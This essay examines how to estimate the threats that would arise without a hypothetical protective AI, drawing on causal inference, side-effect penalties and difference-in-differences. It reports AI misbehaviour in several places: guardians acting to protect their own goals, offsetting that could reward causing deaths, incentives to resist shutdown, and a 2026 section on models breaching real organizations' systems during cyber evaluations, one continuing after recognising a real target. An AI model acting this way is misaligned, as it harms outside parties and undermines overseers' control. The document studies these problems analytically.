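# Estimating how many threats would arise without a protective AI

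## What a protective AI is and why its baseline matters

A guardian, or protective AI, is a hypothetical AI system with standing authority to detect and stop catastrophic threats such as engineered pandemics, large cyberattacks and attacks by other AI systems. Writers on the long-term future of AI have sketched several since 2001, usually arguing that the world would be too dangerous without one. That argument depends on how many threats would arise if the guardian were absent. A baseline is an estimate of that number per year for a specified world without the guardian.

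Nobody appears to have published a baseline for a protective AI. The relevant methods and evidence come from econometrics, policing, fraud detection, cybercrime, atmospheric science and the theory of how AI systems respond to incentives. Applying them to a protective AI is an inference, since no such AI exists to check them against.

### The proposals

In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Eliezer Yudkowsky described a "Sysop", a superintelligent AI that would serve as the operating system for all the matter in the Solar System. He called it "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself". People living under it could do what they liked, except coerce one another.

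His case for the Sysop starts from a world without it, in which superintelligent AIs appear one after another and each runs its own territory. Most may be benign, but sooner or later one will be an aggressor and absorb everyone who lacks impregnable defences. If defences do become impregnable, a ruler can torture the inhabitants of a territory and nobody outside can reach them.

The card argument can be written as a simple formula, though Yudkowsky does not do so. If each new AI has an independent chance *p* of being an aggressor, the chance of at least one aggressor among *n* of them is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *n* at 50, that chance is about 64% if *p* is 2% and about 5% if *p* is 0.1%. Yudkowsky puts no figure on either quantity, and both describe the world without the Sysop. He accepts that his case depends on them, and writes that he would lose his reason for favouring a Sysop if someone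 demonstrated that neither danger existed or that a Sysop would not help.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel's *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011) proposed a less godlike system, an "AI Nanny" somewhat more intelligent than people, connected to worldwide surveillance systems and in control of a large force of robots. It would have built-in goals, with strong inhibitions against changing them and against doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of it beforehand. One of these goals would be to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a number Goertzel calls somewhat arbitrary. The Nanny is meant to delay the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence far exceeds human intelligence. His 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a Nanny that would delay it forever.

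Two of Goertzel's premises are about the world without a Nanny. The first is that as technology advances, individuals and small groups can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources. The second is that people become less able to monitor technology and prevent disasters. He thinks both are likely but not certain. He answers the objection that a Nanny would itself be risky by saying that the question is whether it is better than the alternatives. That is the right question, but answering it requires a baseline estimate of the threats that would arise without a Nanny, which he does not give.

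Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, describe several levels of protective AI. The simplest is a surveillance network with little intelligence of its own, which enforces a ban on self-improving AI. The higher levels are, in order, a large data-driven AI built by an international project, an "AI police" made of many narrow systems, and a full superintelligence. The paper also reports an objection by Muehlhauser and Salamon that making an AI Nanny safe would require solving almost all the safety problems of self-improving AI anyway. Turchin and colleagues concluded that the world then lacked the coordination needed to build a protective AI.

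### What a baseline is for

The obvious use of a baseline is to find out whether the protective AI does any good. If ten years pass without an engineered pandemic, the AI may have prevented several, or nobody may have tried to cause one. The record would look the same either way, so the AI's supporters and critics could both cite it as evidence.

The baseline also affects how much authority the guardian should hold. A system like Goertzel's watches everybody, which takes away their privacy whether or not anyone is plotting anything. Whoever decides to renew, widen or cut its powers has to weigh that loss against the harm that would otherwise occur. Goertzel's 200-year limit makes this comparison unnecessary by fixing the handover in advance, but a review every five years would require it. The higher the baseline, the stronger the case for renewing the system's powers rather than narrowing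 them or shutting it down.

A protective AI could also cause some of the threats it reports. Turchin and colleagues point out that an AI built in the United States to prevent dangerous AI everywhere would have to act against a project in, say, China, which could be an act of war under international law. A government that expected this might launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike. Turchin and colleagues add that even the intention to build such a system could attract the attention of secret services, and that rival AI systems at an advanced stage would resist any attempt to shut them down.

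A provoked threat is one that arises because of something the guardian did. If the guardian's actions provoke a pre-emptive strike, the guardian would be correct to classify the strike as catastrophic. But someone reading the record without a baseline could take the strike as one more reason to have a guardian.

### Threats, detections and harms

A threat is an attempt to cause serious harm, whether or not anyone stops it. It may come from a person, a group, a state or an AI system. This definition excludes accidents, which would need a separate estimate because Goertzel worries about lethal bugs in software and engineered organisms as well as malice.

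An estimate also needs a rule, set beforehand, for when a plan becomes an attempt. One workable rule is that an attempt begins with the first material step, such as ordering the DNA for a pathogen or breaking into a network. A looser rule would also count angry talk, which would make the threat rate (the number of threats per unit of time) many times higher even if the world were no more dangerous.

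A detected threat is one that the guardian or somebody else notices. A successful harm is the serious damage caused by a threat that succeeds. People may detect an attack but fail to stop it. An attack may also fail without anyone noticing it, for example because a microbial culture dies or the code has a bug.

Suppose 100 threats arise in a year. The guardian detects 70 and stops all of them. Of the 30 it misses, 25 fail on their own and 5 succeed. The threat rate is therefore 100 a year, with 70 detections and 5 harms. If detections rise to 90 the next year, the cause may be more attackers or better sensors.

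### Two threat rates, one of them missing

Statisticians have a notation for questions of this sort, the potential-outcomes framework, which goes back to Jerzy Neyman's work on randomized experiments in the 1920s. Take a particular place and period. Write Y(1) for the threat rate there with the guardian, and Y(0) for the rate in the same place and period without it. The guardian's effect on the threat rate is

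Y(1) − Y(0).

A negative result means that the guardian reduces the number of threats that arise. A positive one means that it increases them.

The place either has the guardian in that period or does not, so one of the two rates never occurs and cannot be observed. Paul Holland named this the "fundamental problem of causal inference" in 1986, and *Causal Inference* (2025), a comparison of three frameworks, treats it as a problem of missing data. When a guardian is operating, the missing rate is Y(0), the baseline. Even Y(1) is only partly observable, because some threats go undetected.

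Records from before the guardian's launch do not show how many threats would have arisen without it after that date. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) points out that a unit in this framework can be as narrow as one individual at one moment. By the same logic, the world in the year before launch is a different unit from the world in the year after. Laboratory equipment may get cheaper between the two years, and wars may start or end. The earlier year can stand in for the later one only if we assume that such changes would not have affected the threat rate, or that we can correct for them.

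Medical trials give a drug to a random half of the patients and use the average result among the rest to estimate how the treated half would have fared without it. A single AI protecting the whole world leaves no comparison group. When randomization isn't feasible, according to *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (2026), the usual methods substitute assumptions for the missing data, and none of them produces the actual counterfactual outcome. Any estimate of a protective AI's baseline would therefore be only as good as its assumptions.

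The guardian's benefit depends on how many threats succeed as well as how many arise. Suppose Y(0) is 40 threats a year and 5% of them would get past ordinary defences, causing 2 successful harms a year. If the guardian deters nobody but cuts the success rate to 1%, the harms fall to 0.4 a year. The guardian then prevents 1.6 harms a year, even though Y(1) − Y(0), the change in the number of threats, is zero. Both figures also depend on what "without the guardian" means, since human agencies and lesser AI tools might or might not take its place.

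### Why a count of interventions is not a baseline

A protective AI would presumably log its interventions, but the total would not be a reliable count of the threats the world would have faced without it. One of Yudkowsky's illustrations helps show why. He suggests that under a discreet Sysop, his term for such an AI, a person could do anything with the matter he controls until he tried to turn it into a laser aimed at your house. He would then get an "illegal operation" error.

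The number of errors differs from the baseline. Some errors come from people who mean to kill their neighbours, but others come from people who were only considering it and would soon have dropped the idea. Some are false alarms, such as one caused by a hobbyist's telescope that looked like a weapon. A few are provoked threats, from people who resent the Sysop so much that they attack because it forbids them to. The count also misses people who belong in the baseline but generate no error, such as a would-be murderer who doesn't build a laser because he knows it will never fire.

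The bookkeeping is short. Let *N* be the number of interventions in a year, with one intervention for each case. Take away the false alarms, *F*, and the early-stage plans that people would have abandoned before any material step, *A*. Add the threats that the guardian missed, *M*. The result is the threat rate with the guardian:

Y(1) = *N* − *F* − *A* + *M*.

To get from there to the baseline, take away the provoked threats, *P*, and add the threats that the guardian deterred, *D*:

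Y(0) = Y(1) − *P* + *D*.

The two guardians in this table are invented. Their logs are the same length and contain the same number of mistakes.

| Cases in one year | Guardian that mostly deters | Guardian that mostly provokes |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions, *N* | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| False alarms, *F* | 300 | 300 |
| Plans people would have abandoned, *A* | 100 | 100 |
| Missed threats, *M* | 10 | 10 |
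| **Threat rate with the guardian, Y(1)** | **610** | **610** |
| Provoked threats, *P* | 10 | 550 |
| Deterred threats, *D* | 900 | 40 |
| **Baseline, Y(0)** | **1,500** | **100** |

One guardian reduces the number of threats by 890 a year, and the other increases it by 510. An auditor who reviewed every intervention and separated real threats from false alarms without error would count 610 real threats in both cases, because the two guardians differ only in *P* and *D*. Estimating *P* requires working out why each attacker acted. *D* is harder to estimate because a person who never starts leaves nothing to investigate. A guardian that deterred everyone would have an empty log and would look like a waste of money.

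The other terms are also hard to determine. Once the guardian has broken up a plot, nobody can observe whether the plotters would have given up anyway. Some interventions would also protect the guardian more than the public. Goertzel's Nanny, for example, has a mandate to prevent any technology that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals. A laboratory it closed for that reason alone might have posed no danger to anyone if the Nanny had not existed.

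### Two obstacles to an estimate

The log does not contain Y(0), so an analyst has to get it from somewhere else, most naturally from a region that the guardian does not protect. The standard framework permits this if units do not interfere with one another. *A clarification on the links between potential outcomes and do-interventions* (2023) states that this condition excludes cases where the treatment of one unit affects the outcome of another. A guardian would very probably violate the condition, so there may be no unaffected region to compare with. Attackers who find one country too well defended may move to the next, and fear of the guardian may deter people in places it does not cover. A worldwide Nanny or a Sysop would leave no region uncovered.

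The other obstacle is that anyone estimating how many threats would arise without the guardian would be relying largely on data the guardian had produced. Its sensors would detect possible threats, and its classifiers would determine which ones counted. Its interventions would cut short the cases that could have shown whether an alarm was justified. Payment companies already have this problem on a small scale when they block a suspicious transaction and never learn whether it was fraud. The guardian's public warnings would also change what attackers and defenders do next.

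## Which world without the guardian is meant

The world without the guardian could be one where nobody ever deployed it, one where its operators switch it off for good today after it has run for years, or one where it stands idle for one short period, say a month, and then resumes. It could also be one where ordinary protection, such as police, health agencies, security teams and lesser AI tools, replaces the guardian. This last case can overlap with the others, because ordinary protection could take over today or could have been in charge all along.

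These worlds can have very different threat rates, even if everyone agrees on the facts about the guardian. An analyst has to choose one before collecting any data, and the right choice depends on the decision the estimate is for.

### Baselines in research on side effects

The closest existing work concerns side effects, the unwanted changes an AI agent makes while doing a task. A robot carrying a box across a room may break a vase on the way. One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the agent's reward whenever it changes the world. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the total reward at each step as

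r − β · d(s, s′).

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the actual state of the world, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far apart the two states are, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Choosing s′ is much like choosing a world for Y(0), although these researchers use the baseline to restrain an agent rather than to measure what a guardian achieves.

One candidate for s′ is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began, but the world also changes for reasons unrelated to the agent. Krakovna and colleagues simulated a sushi restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. With two of the three penalties they tried, an agent penalised for departures from the starting state took the dish off the belt, because the customer eating the sushi would count as a change. Comparing the world before and after a guardian begins work has the same flaw,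 because the comparison includes changes the guardian did not cause.

The inaction baseline avoids this. It is the world as it would be today if the agent had done nothing since the start. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, use a similar baseline, the world in which nobody ever succeeds in turning the AI on. To make that world well defined, they imagine the start signal passing through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. They compare the likely future if the signal gets through with the likely future if it doesn't.

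*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) notes in a footnote that an AI that does nothing differs slightly from one that nobody deployed, because an agent's mere presence can influence its surroundings. For a guardian, this difference could be the most important consideration, since an idle guardian would still deter people who believed it was working. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest sealing their AI off so that nobody can see whether it is active. This would remove the effect of its presence, but would hardly suit a guardian whose job includes deterrence.

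The stepwise inaction baseline starts from the world as it is now, after everything the agent has done so far, and supposes that the agent does nothing for one step. This corresponds to the guardian standing idle for a month. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) describes a longer version called future inaction, in which the agent stops acting from now on. This is the closest match to switching the guardian off today.

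No baseline in this work exactly matches replacement by ordinary protection, but some come close. In one of Armstrong and Levinstein's set-ups, a human or a chatbot sends a message if the AI never turns on. Krakovna and colleagues note that for a self-driving car on a winding road, doing nothing means crashing, and they suggest "following the road" as a better default. Similarly, comparing a guardian with no defence at all gives it credit for stopping every attack that the police would have stopped.

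### The vase on the conveyor belt

The inaction baseline can also lead an agent to undo what it was rewarded for doing. In another simulation by Krakovna and colleagues, a vase travels along a conveyor belt and will break if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking it off. With several versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off, collected the points and then put it back on the belt to break.

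If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so the baseline includes a broken vase. An intact vase is a deviation from that baseline, and the agent is penalized for it at every step. Because the agent gets the reward only once, its best move after collecting it is to return the world to the baseline, which the researchers call offsetting.

The stepwise baseline removes the incentive. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it there, so the penalty stops. In the experiments, every penalty that used this baseline performed well on the vase task.

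For a guardian, offsetting could be horrible. Suppose its designers wanted to stop it from changing more of the world than its job requires, so they penalized it for differences from the world where it was never deployed. If it then stopped a plot that would have killed a thousand people, their survival would count as a difference, and the guardian would have an incentive to bring about their deaths some other way. This extrapolates from a toy example about a vase, but the penalty is calculated the same way.

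Some offsetting is desirable, though. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, imagine an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside, so it should offset its action by closing the door. They argue that the cases differ because saving the vase on the belt was the purpose of the task, whereas opening the door was only a means of getting to the shop. By that test, a guardian whose surveillance has alarmed a government should try to calm the government, but should not undo its rescues.

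Krakovna and colleagues propose keeping the inaction baseline and rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done, so that the agent has no reason to undo its work ("offsetting"). Lindner and colleagues object that an agent that keeps earning rewards after finishing has an incentive to prevent its own shutdown. That incentive is especially bad in a guardian. Lindner and colleagues regard offsetting as an unsolved problem.

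A baseline used only for measurement creates none of these incentives. They arise once the guardian's reward, or perhaps its powers, depends on the result.

### Ten threats or fourteen

The stepwise baseline has a different weakness, which matters even when the baseline is used only for measurement. It treats damage that the agent has already set in motion as part of the natural course of events. For example, once an agent has dropped a vase from a tall building, the vase will break even if the agent does nothing more, so the baseline does not count the break as the agent's effect.

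In a hypothetical world, ten threats arise each month whether or not a guardian exists. The guardian deters nobody, and its interventions each month provoke four more threats the next month, so 14 threats arise every month from the guardian's second month on.

The never-deployed baseline for May is 10 threats. If the guardian is idle only during May, the four threats that its April interventions provoked still arise, bringing the total to 14. The one-month-idle baseline therefore counts provoked threats as natural ones.

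The choice of world without the guardian affects how much good the guardian seems to do. Suppose the guardian stops 12 of the 14 threats, and every threat that nobody stops causes one serious harm. In the last row of the table, ordinary defenders would have stopped five of the ten threats.

| World used for comparison | Threats a month | Harms a month | Harms with the guardian | Harms prevented |
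|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian idle for one month, no other defence | 14 | 14 | 2 | 12 |
| Guardian never deployed, no other defence | 10 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Guardian never deployed, ordinary defenders at work | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

So the guardian prevents 12, 8 or 3 harms a month, depending on which world without it we compare against. A supporter who quotes 12 and a critic who quotes 3 could both have calculated correctly from the same record.

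Researchers partially repair the stepwise baseline with an inaction rollout, which continues both versions of the world with the agent doing nothing and compares later outcomes as well. If the guardian works in May and is idle in June, there are 2 harms in May and 14 in June, a total of 16. If it is idle in both months, there are 14 and then 10, a total of 24. Its work in May therefore prevented 8 harms, the same number as in the never-deployed comparison without other defence. The figures agree because provocation in this example lasts exactly one month. If a grievance took three years to lead to an attack, the comparison would have to run for three years.

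Krakovna and colleagues use their door example to show a flaw in the repair. Under the rollout, the agent is penalized for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, and the penalty is the same whether or not it closes the door afterwards. A guardian could be in a similar position. In May, it would be penalized for the four people it has provoked. In June, their attacks would be part of the default, so it would get full credit for stopping them, just as it would for four attackers it had nothing to do with. Under a never-deployed baseline, it would get no credit for stopping attacks it caused.

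Ten a month is also only an average. If threats arise independently, about 39 months in 40 will have between 4 and 17. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, faced similar randomness in a game whose patterns grow and die by themselves. They sampled 1,000 states from the game with the agent and 1,000 without it, and compared the two distributions.

These averages are enough to judge a guardian's overall value, but they can't show whether it prevented a particular attack. Krakovna and colleagues describe a visitor who knocks over a vase 10% of the time. To judge the agent's effect on one visit, they would want to know whether the visitor was going to knock over the vase that time, but they say it is unclear how anyone could find out outside a simulation.

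### What a shutdown leaves behind

So far we have assumed that the guardian has deterred nobody, that ordinary defenders have kept their skills, and that attackers have not changed their timing. Relaxing these assumptions makes the estimates for the four absences differ more. The numbers here are invented because no one has ever switched off a guardian, but real withdrawals of protection offer some evidence about similar effects.

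The guardian may keep deterring attackers after it stops running. Suppose it deters six would-be attackers a month, in addition to the ten it fails to deter and the four it provokes. The never-deployed baseline is now 16 threats a month. The rate with the guardian running is still 14, and it stays at 14 during an idle month if nobody notices that the guardian is idle.

After a permanent shutdown, the rate would first fall because the provocation stops, then rise as people lose their fear. If two of the six return in the second month, four in the third and all six in the fourth, the monthly figures are 14, 12, 14 and 16. An observer who stopped counting after two months would report a baseline of 12 and conclude that the guardian increases the number of threats, although it reduces the number in the long run. Ordinary protection would also deter some of the six, so replacing the guardian with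 it would lead to fewer threats than leaving no protection.

Human defenders may have lost their skills while the guardian did their work. They would have stopped five threats in ten if it had never existed, but after a decade of relying on it, perhaps they can stop only two. In the earlier example of a guardian that deters nobody, a shutdown would then lead to eight harms a month once the provoked threats had died away, compared with two while the guardian is running. The guardian now appears to prevent six harms a month, twice the three in the table, although it is no better at its job than before.

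Naiff and Goel point out that reversing a change made long ago can do severe harm, because people have since made decisions that depend on it. This applies to removing the guardian. If it were idle for only a month, defenders would not have time to relearn anything, but a planned handover could give them time to train first.

Some attackers may wait until the guardian is gone before they attack. Suppose eleven threats a month would arise if the guardian had never been deployed, but with it running, one attacker each month postpones an attack until it is shut down. After two years, 24 attackers are waiting. If they all strike in the first month after a shutdown, that month has 39 threats: the 24 postponed attacks, eleven new threats and four that the guardian provoked the month before. An estimate of the never-deployed baseline based on that month would be about three and a half times the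 true figure of eleven.

If the guardian were idle for a month, there could be few attacks or a burst of them, depending on whether the waiting attackers knew about it in advance. If ordinary protection took the guardian's place and looked strong enough, some of them might keep waiting.

### Breaches during safety tests in 2026

Protective work has already caused some harm of this kind on a small scale. AI companies test their models' hacking ability before release, partly to decide what safeguards the models need. In 2026 some of these tests affected outsiders. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that the exercises were simulations.

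The review began after OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by investigators who spent six days at OpenAI, describes that incident as a hack that the agents coordinated over several days.

A testing programme is far from being a guardian, but these breaches would not have occurred if the companies had never run the tests. In that world, the companies would also know less about what their models can do, which might lead to other harms. A world in which they only paused testing would still contain the earlier breaches. Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first signs of trouble, but its earliest incidents dated from April.

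The incidents are also hard to classify. Anthropic considers its own closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. The incidents may not count as threats at all, since it is unclear whether a model is attempting to harm an organization if it believes the organization is fictional. In one incident, though, the model recognized that the target was real and carried on. An auditor would need a rule for such cases before counting them for or against the testing. The two organizations that Anthropic had reached hadn't noticed anything, so a count based on victims' reports would have missed those incidents.

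### Matching the absence to the decision

Judging whether the guardian was worth building requires a comparison with the world in which it was never deployed and people had ordinary protection instead. In the table, that comparison gives 3 harms prevented a month. The larger figures include attacks that the guardian provoked or that somebody else would have stopped.

The world in which the guardian was never deployed becomes harder to describe with every year the guardian runs. Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits and votes differently, so a different candidate wins. Armstrong and Levinstein would leave out such accidents and count only the effects that someone could have predicted beforehand. That seems a sensible rule for a guardian too, since nobody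 could work out how ten years of elections would have gone without it.

They also remark that if their AI failed to start, people would probably just try again. Similarly, if one country had cancelled its guardian, another might have built one a year later. Anyone estimating the baseline has to say whether the never-deployed world lacks only this guardian or all guardians.

For deciding whether to switch the guardian off, the relevant world is the one that would follow a shutdown today, with whatever protection the operators would actually put in place. This comparison includes attackers who have been waiting for a shutdown and defenders who lack skill, even if the guardian caused both problems, because the public would have to live with them.

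But this comparison favours a guardian that has made people dependent on it. In the example of lost skills, its apparent value doubled because the human defenders got worse. A review should therefore also report the never-deployed figure. The gap between the two figures, three harms a month in that example, measures how much of the guardian's present value comes from dependence. If the gap is large, the reviewers have a reason to retrain the defenders and hand the work back to them gradually, an option they would overlook if they only compared leaving the guardian on with turning it off.

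The never-deployed comparison can hide the fact that a guardian is creating threats. If a guardian deters six threats a month and provokes four, the rate falls from 16 to 14, which shows only the net improvement. The one-month-idle comparison also hides the provoked threats if the analyst looks only at the idle month, which has 14 threats like any other.

The month after the pause is more informative. A month that follows normal operation has 14 threats, while a month that follows an idle one has 10. If nobody noticed the pause, deterrence was the same in both cases, so the difference of four is the number of threats the guardian provoked. In practice, attackers would probably notice, because with no other defence in place, twelve more attacks than usual would succeed during the idle month. Monthly counts also vary so much by chance that ten could not be reliably distinguished from fourteen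 after a single pause.

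## Difference-in-differences and synthetic control with uncovered regions

The never-deployed world is easiest to estimate if the guardian covers only some regions and leaves the rest to their own police, health agencies and security teams. If nothing it does in the covered regions changes the number of threats elsewhere, the uncovered regions show what happens under ordinary protection alone. We need that comparison to judge whether the guardian was worth building.

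The second assumption is strong, because any spillover between regions would violate it. But both standard methods rely on it, and they are easier to follow when it holds. Coverage, meaning how strongly the guardian protects a region, could take any value from 0 to 1, but every region here has either 0 or 1 to keep the arithmetic simple.

### Difference-in-differences

In the year before deployment, the regions that will get the guardian have 100 threats in total and the others have 80. In the following year, with the guardian running, the covered regions have 70 and the uncovered ones have 90.

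Comparing the covered regions with their own past gives a fall of 30, which understates the AI's effect because threats were rising elsewhere and would presumably have risen in the covered regions too. Comparing the two groups in the second year gives a difference of only 20, which is also too small because the covered regions were more dangerous to begin with.

Difference-in-differences deals with both problems. The analyst takes the change in the uncovered regions, which is +10, as the change the covered regions would have had without the guardian. The baseline is therefore 100 + 10 = 110, and the effect is 70 − 110 = −40. In one line, with *c* for covered, *u* for uncovered and the numbers 1 and 2 for the two years:

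effect = (Y_c2 − Y_c1) − (Y_u2 − Y_u1) = (70 − 100) − (90 − 80) = −40.

Estimating this number from the guardian's log would require separate estimates of the threats it deterred and the threats it provoked. Difference-in-differences requires neither, but it also can't separate the two effects. A guardian that deterred 40 threats and provoked none would produce the same four counts as one that deterred 140 and provoked 100.

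The calculation is only as good as an assumption called parallel trends. de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2021), in *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, state it as follows, where Y(0) is again the threat rate without the guardian and E is an expected value:

E[Y_c2(0) − Y_c1(0)] = E[Y_u2(0) − Y_u1(0)].

This assumes that without the guardian, both groups would have changed by the same amount. If they would have changed by different amounts, the estimate is off by the difference. For example, if the covered regions would have risen by 25 rather than 10, the true baseline is 125 and the true effect is −55, so the estimate of −40 is off by 15.

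Nobody can check the assumption for the years after deployment, because the covered regions are never uncovered in those years. But an analyst can compare the two groups before deployment. If their threat counts rose and fell together for ten years, it is more believable that they would have continued to do so without the AI.

Whether parallel trends holds also depends on whether changes are measured in counts or percentages. The uncovered regions went from 80 to 90, a rise of 10 threats, or 12.5%. If the covered regions would have had the same percentage rise, their baseline is 112.5 instead of 110. The gap is small because the two groups start at similar levels. If the uncovered regions had gone from 10 to 20, the baseline for the covered regions would be 110 if we add and 200 if we multiply. *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (Callaway, 2022) says that economic theory often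 gives no reason to expect regional and yearly influences to be additive, and that researchers would find it hard to judge beforehand whether they are.

Callaway's review also explains how treated regions can differ from the others. In the usual model, a region's untreated outcome is the sum of a part common to all regions in a given year, a permanent part specific to the region, and a remainder that varies over time. Treated regions may differ from the others in their permanent part, but the method assumes they weren't chosen because of their remainder. So the method would still work if the guardian's operators started with regions that have always been dangerous, but not if they started with regions that have just had a bad year.

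For example, suppose a region that normally has 100 threats a year has 130 by chance, and its frightened government asks for the guardian. The next year the number falls back to 100, as it would have done anyway, while the uncovered regions stay at 80. Difference-in-differences would estimate that the guardian prevented 30 threats, when it prevented none. The opposite error would occur if operators used good intelligence to cover regions where threats were about to rise. The method would then underestimate how many threats the guardian prevented.

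A further assumption is no anticipation, which means that the guardian does not affect the threat rate before it starts operating. Attackers who know the start date in advance can easily violate this assumption.

Even if every assumption holds, chance limits the estimate's precision. If threats arise independently, the estimate of −40 has a 95% range of about −76 to −4, because it combines the random variation in all four counts. With a tenth as many threats (10, 7, 8 and 9), the estimate is −4, with a range of −15 to +7. The guardian could then be cutting threats by a third, and four annual counts would not be enough to detect it.

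### Extending coverage one region at a time

Operators would probably add regions to a real guardian's coverage in stages, which economists call a staggered rollout. This gives analysts more comparisons, but some of them are misleading.

*Improved Inference for CSDID Using the Cluster Jackknife* (Karim, MacKinnon and colleagues, 2026) uses an example with three regions and three periods to explain the problem. The threat counts below are invented to fit that example. Without a guardian, each region would have 100 threats in the first year, 110 in the second and 120 in the third. The guardian removes 20 threats in its first year in a region and 50 in its second, when it has more local data.

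| Region | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, covered from year 2 | 100 | 90 | 70 |
| B, covered from year 3 | 100 | 110 | 100 |
| C, never covered | 100 | 110 | 120 |

Comparing A with C gives −10 − 10 = −20 between years 1 and 2, and −30 − 20 = −50 between years 1 and 3. Comparing B with C between years 2 and 3 gives −20. All three estimates are correct. For year 2, the analyst could also use B as a control for A, since B was not yet covered.

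The faulty comparison uses A as a control for B. The guardian removed 20 threats in B in year 3, but the comparison makes it look as though it added 10, because B's count fell by 10 between years 2 and 3 while A's fell by 20. A's count was falling because the guardian was becoming more effective there, and the comparison treats that improvement as the natural trend. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille show that such a comparison yields B's effect in year 3, minus A's effect in year 3, plus A's effect in year 2, which here is −20 + 50 − 20 = +10.

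The error can also make the guardian look more effective than it is. Suppose attackers adapt, so that the guardian removes 50 threats in its first year in a region but only 20 in its second. The same comparison now gives −50 + 20 − 50 = −80, although the true effect in B is −50.

Economists made these "forbidden comparisons" for decades without noticing. Their standard tool was a regression with a constant for every region, a constant for every year and a single number for the policy's effect, and it averages good and bad comparisons together. Applied to regions A and B alone, it averages −20 and +10 to get −5, even though the guardian always removes at least 20 threats from a region it covers. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille found that 26 of 100 highly cited papers published in the *American Economic Review* between 2015 and 2019 had estimated a regression of this type. The regression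 works if the effect is the same in every region and year, so those results aren't necessarily wrong, but a guardian's effect is unlikely to be that uniform.

The newer methods calculate each valid comparison separately and then average them. In the three-region example, the procedure that Karim and colleagues study gives a default average of (−20 − 50 − 20) / 3 = −30.

Analysts still have to decide whether to use regions awaiting coverage as controls. These regions often resemble the covered ones more closely than regions that will never join do. But Ciaccio (2025), in *Distributional Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, warns that units awaiting a policy may change their behaviour once it has begun elsewhere, in which case units that never get it are the safer comparison. For example, a government that expects the guardian next spring might stop hiring cyber defenders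 this autumn, and an attacker there might hurry to act before the guardian arrives.

The comparison ends when the last region joins. If the guardian covers C in year 4, no uncovered region is left to show what year 4 would have been like without it, and only forbidden comparisons remain. Callaway advises leaving out periods after every unit has been treated. A rollout that takes three years to reach every region therefore yields at most two years of evidence about the region that joined first. That is too short to show whether the guardian still works after ten years, when attackers would have had plenty of practice against it.

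The number of regions matters as well as the number of years. When only a few regions receive a policy, the usual tests too often find an effect where there is none. Karim and colleagues find that the newer methods have this problem at least as badly as the old regression. They propose recalculating the estimate with one region left out at a time, which greatly reduces the problem in simulations but does not eliminate it in some settings with few treated regions. Starting a guardian in two or three large countries would create such a setting, however many threats those countries recorded.

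### Police guards in Buenos Aires

Researchers who study policing have long struggled to measure the effect of protection that is concentrated where the danger is. Cities with more crime hire more police, so a naive comparison can make police seem to have no effect on crime, or even to increase it. In one survey of 22 studies from the 1980s, 18 found that crime either rose with police presence or was unrelated to it.

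In *Do Police Reduce Crime?*, Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2004) study police who were assigned to streets for reasons unrelated to car theft. On 18 July 1994 a bomb destroyed the main Jewish centre in Buenos Aires and killed 85 people. A week later the government ordered round-the-clock police protection for more than 270 Jewish and Muslim institutions in Argentina. The guards were there to stop terrorists, but they might also deter car thieves.

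The researchers obtained police records for three neighbourhoods from April to December 1994, which contained 794 unarmed car thefts. The neighbourhoods had 876 blocks and 37 of the protected institutions. A block is the stretch of street from one corner to the next, about 100 metres long. Blocks more than two blocks away from an institution were the main comparison group.

After July, guarded blocks had 0.081 fewer car thefts a month than parallel trends would predict. The comparison blocks averaged 0.108, so the reduction was about 75%. Blocks one or two away from a guard showed no significant change over the whole period. In August alone, thefts one block away fell, and Di Tella and Schargrodsky speculate that thieves needed time to realise the guards never left their posts.

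They also tested the parallel trends assumption by pretending that the attack had happened at the end of April, May or June, and found no effect for any of these dates. When they searched for the date at which thefts on the guarded blocks diverged from those on other blocks, they found the end of July, when the guards arrived. They estimated that parking bans outside the institutions could account for a reduction of only 0.012 thefts, a small part of the result, because the bans covered at most 11% of the parking on those blocks.

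The original study acknowledges that thieves might have gone elsewhere in a way it could not measure. *Do Police Reduce Crime?*, a 2013 chapter by Donohue, Ho and Leahy that borrows the study's title, centres its reanalysis on this possibility. If thieves moved from guarded to unguarded blocks, the unguarded blocks no longer show what would have happened without guards. Police reassignments could have caused the same problem. In Once, one of the three neighbourhoods, more than a third of about 200 officers moved to guard duty. The original study reports that the police drafted in replacements from desk jobs and the mounted branch, but nobody has block-by-block data on where officers were.

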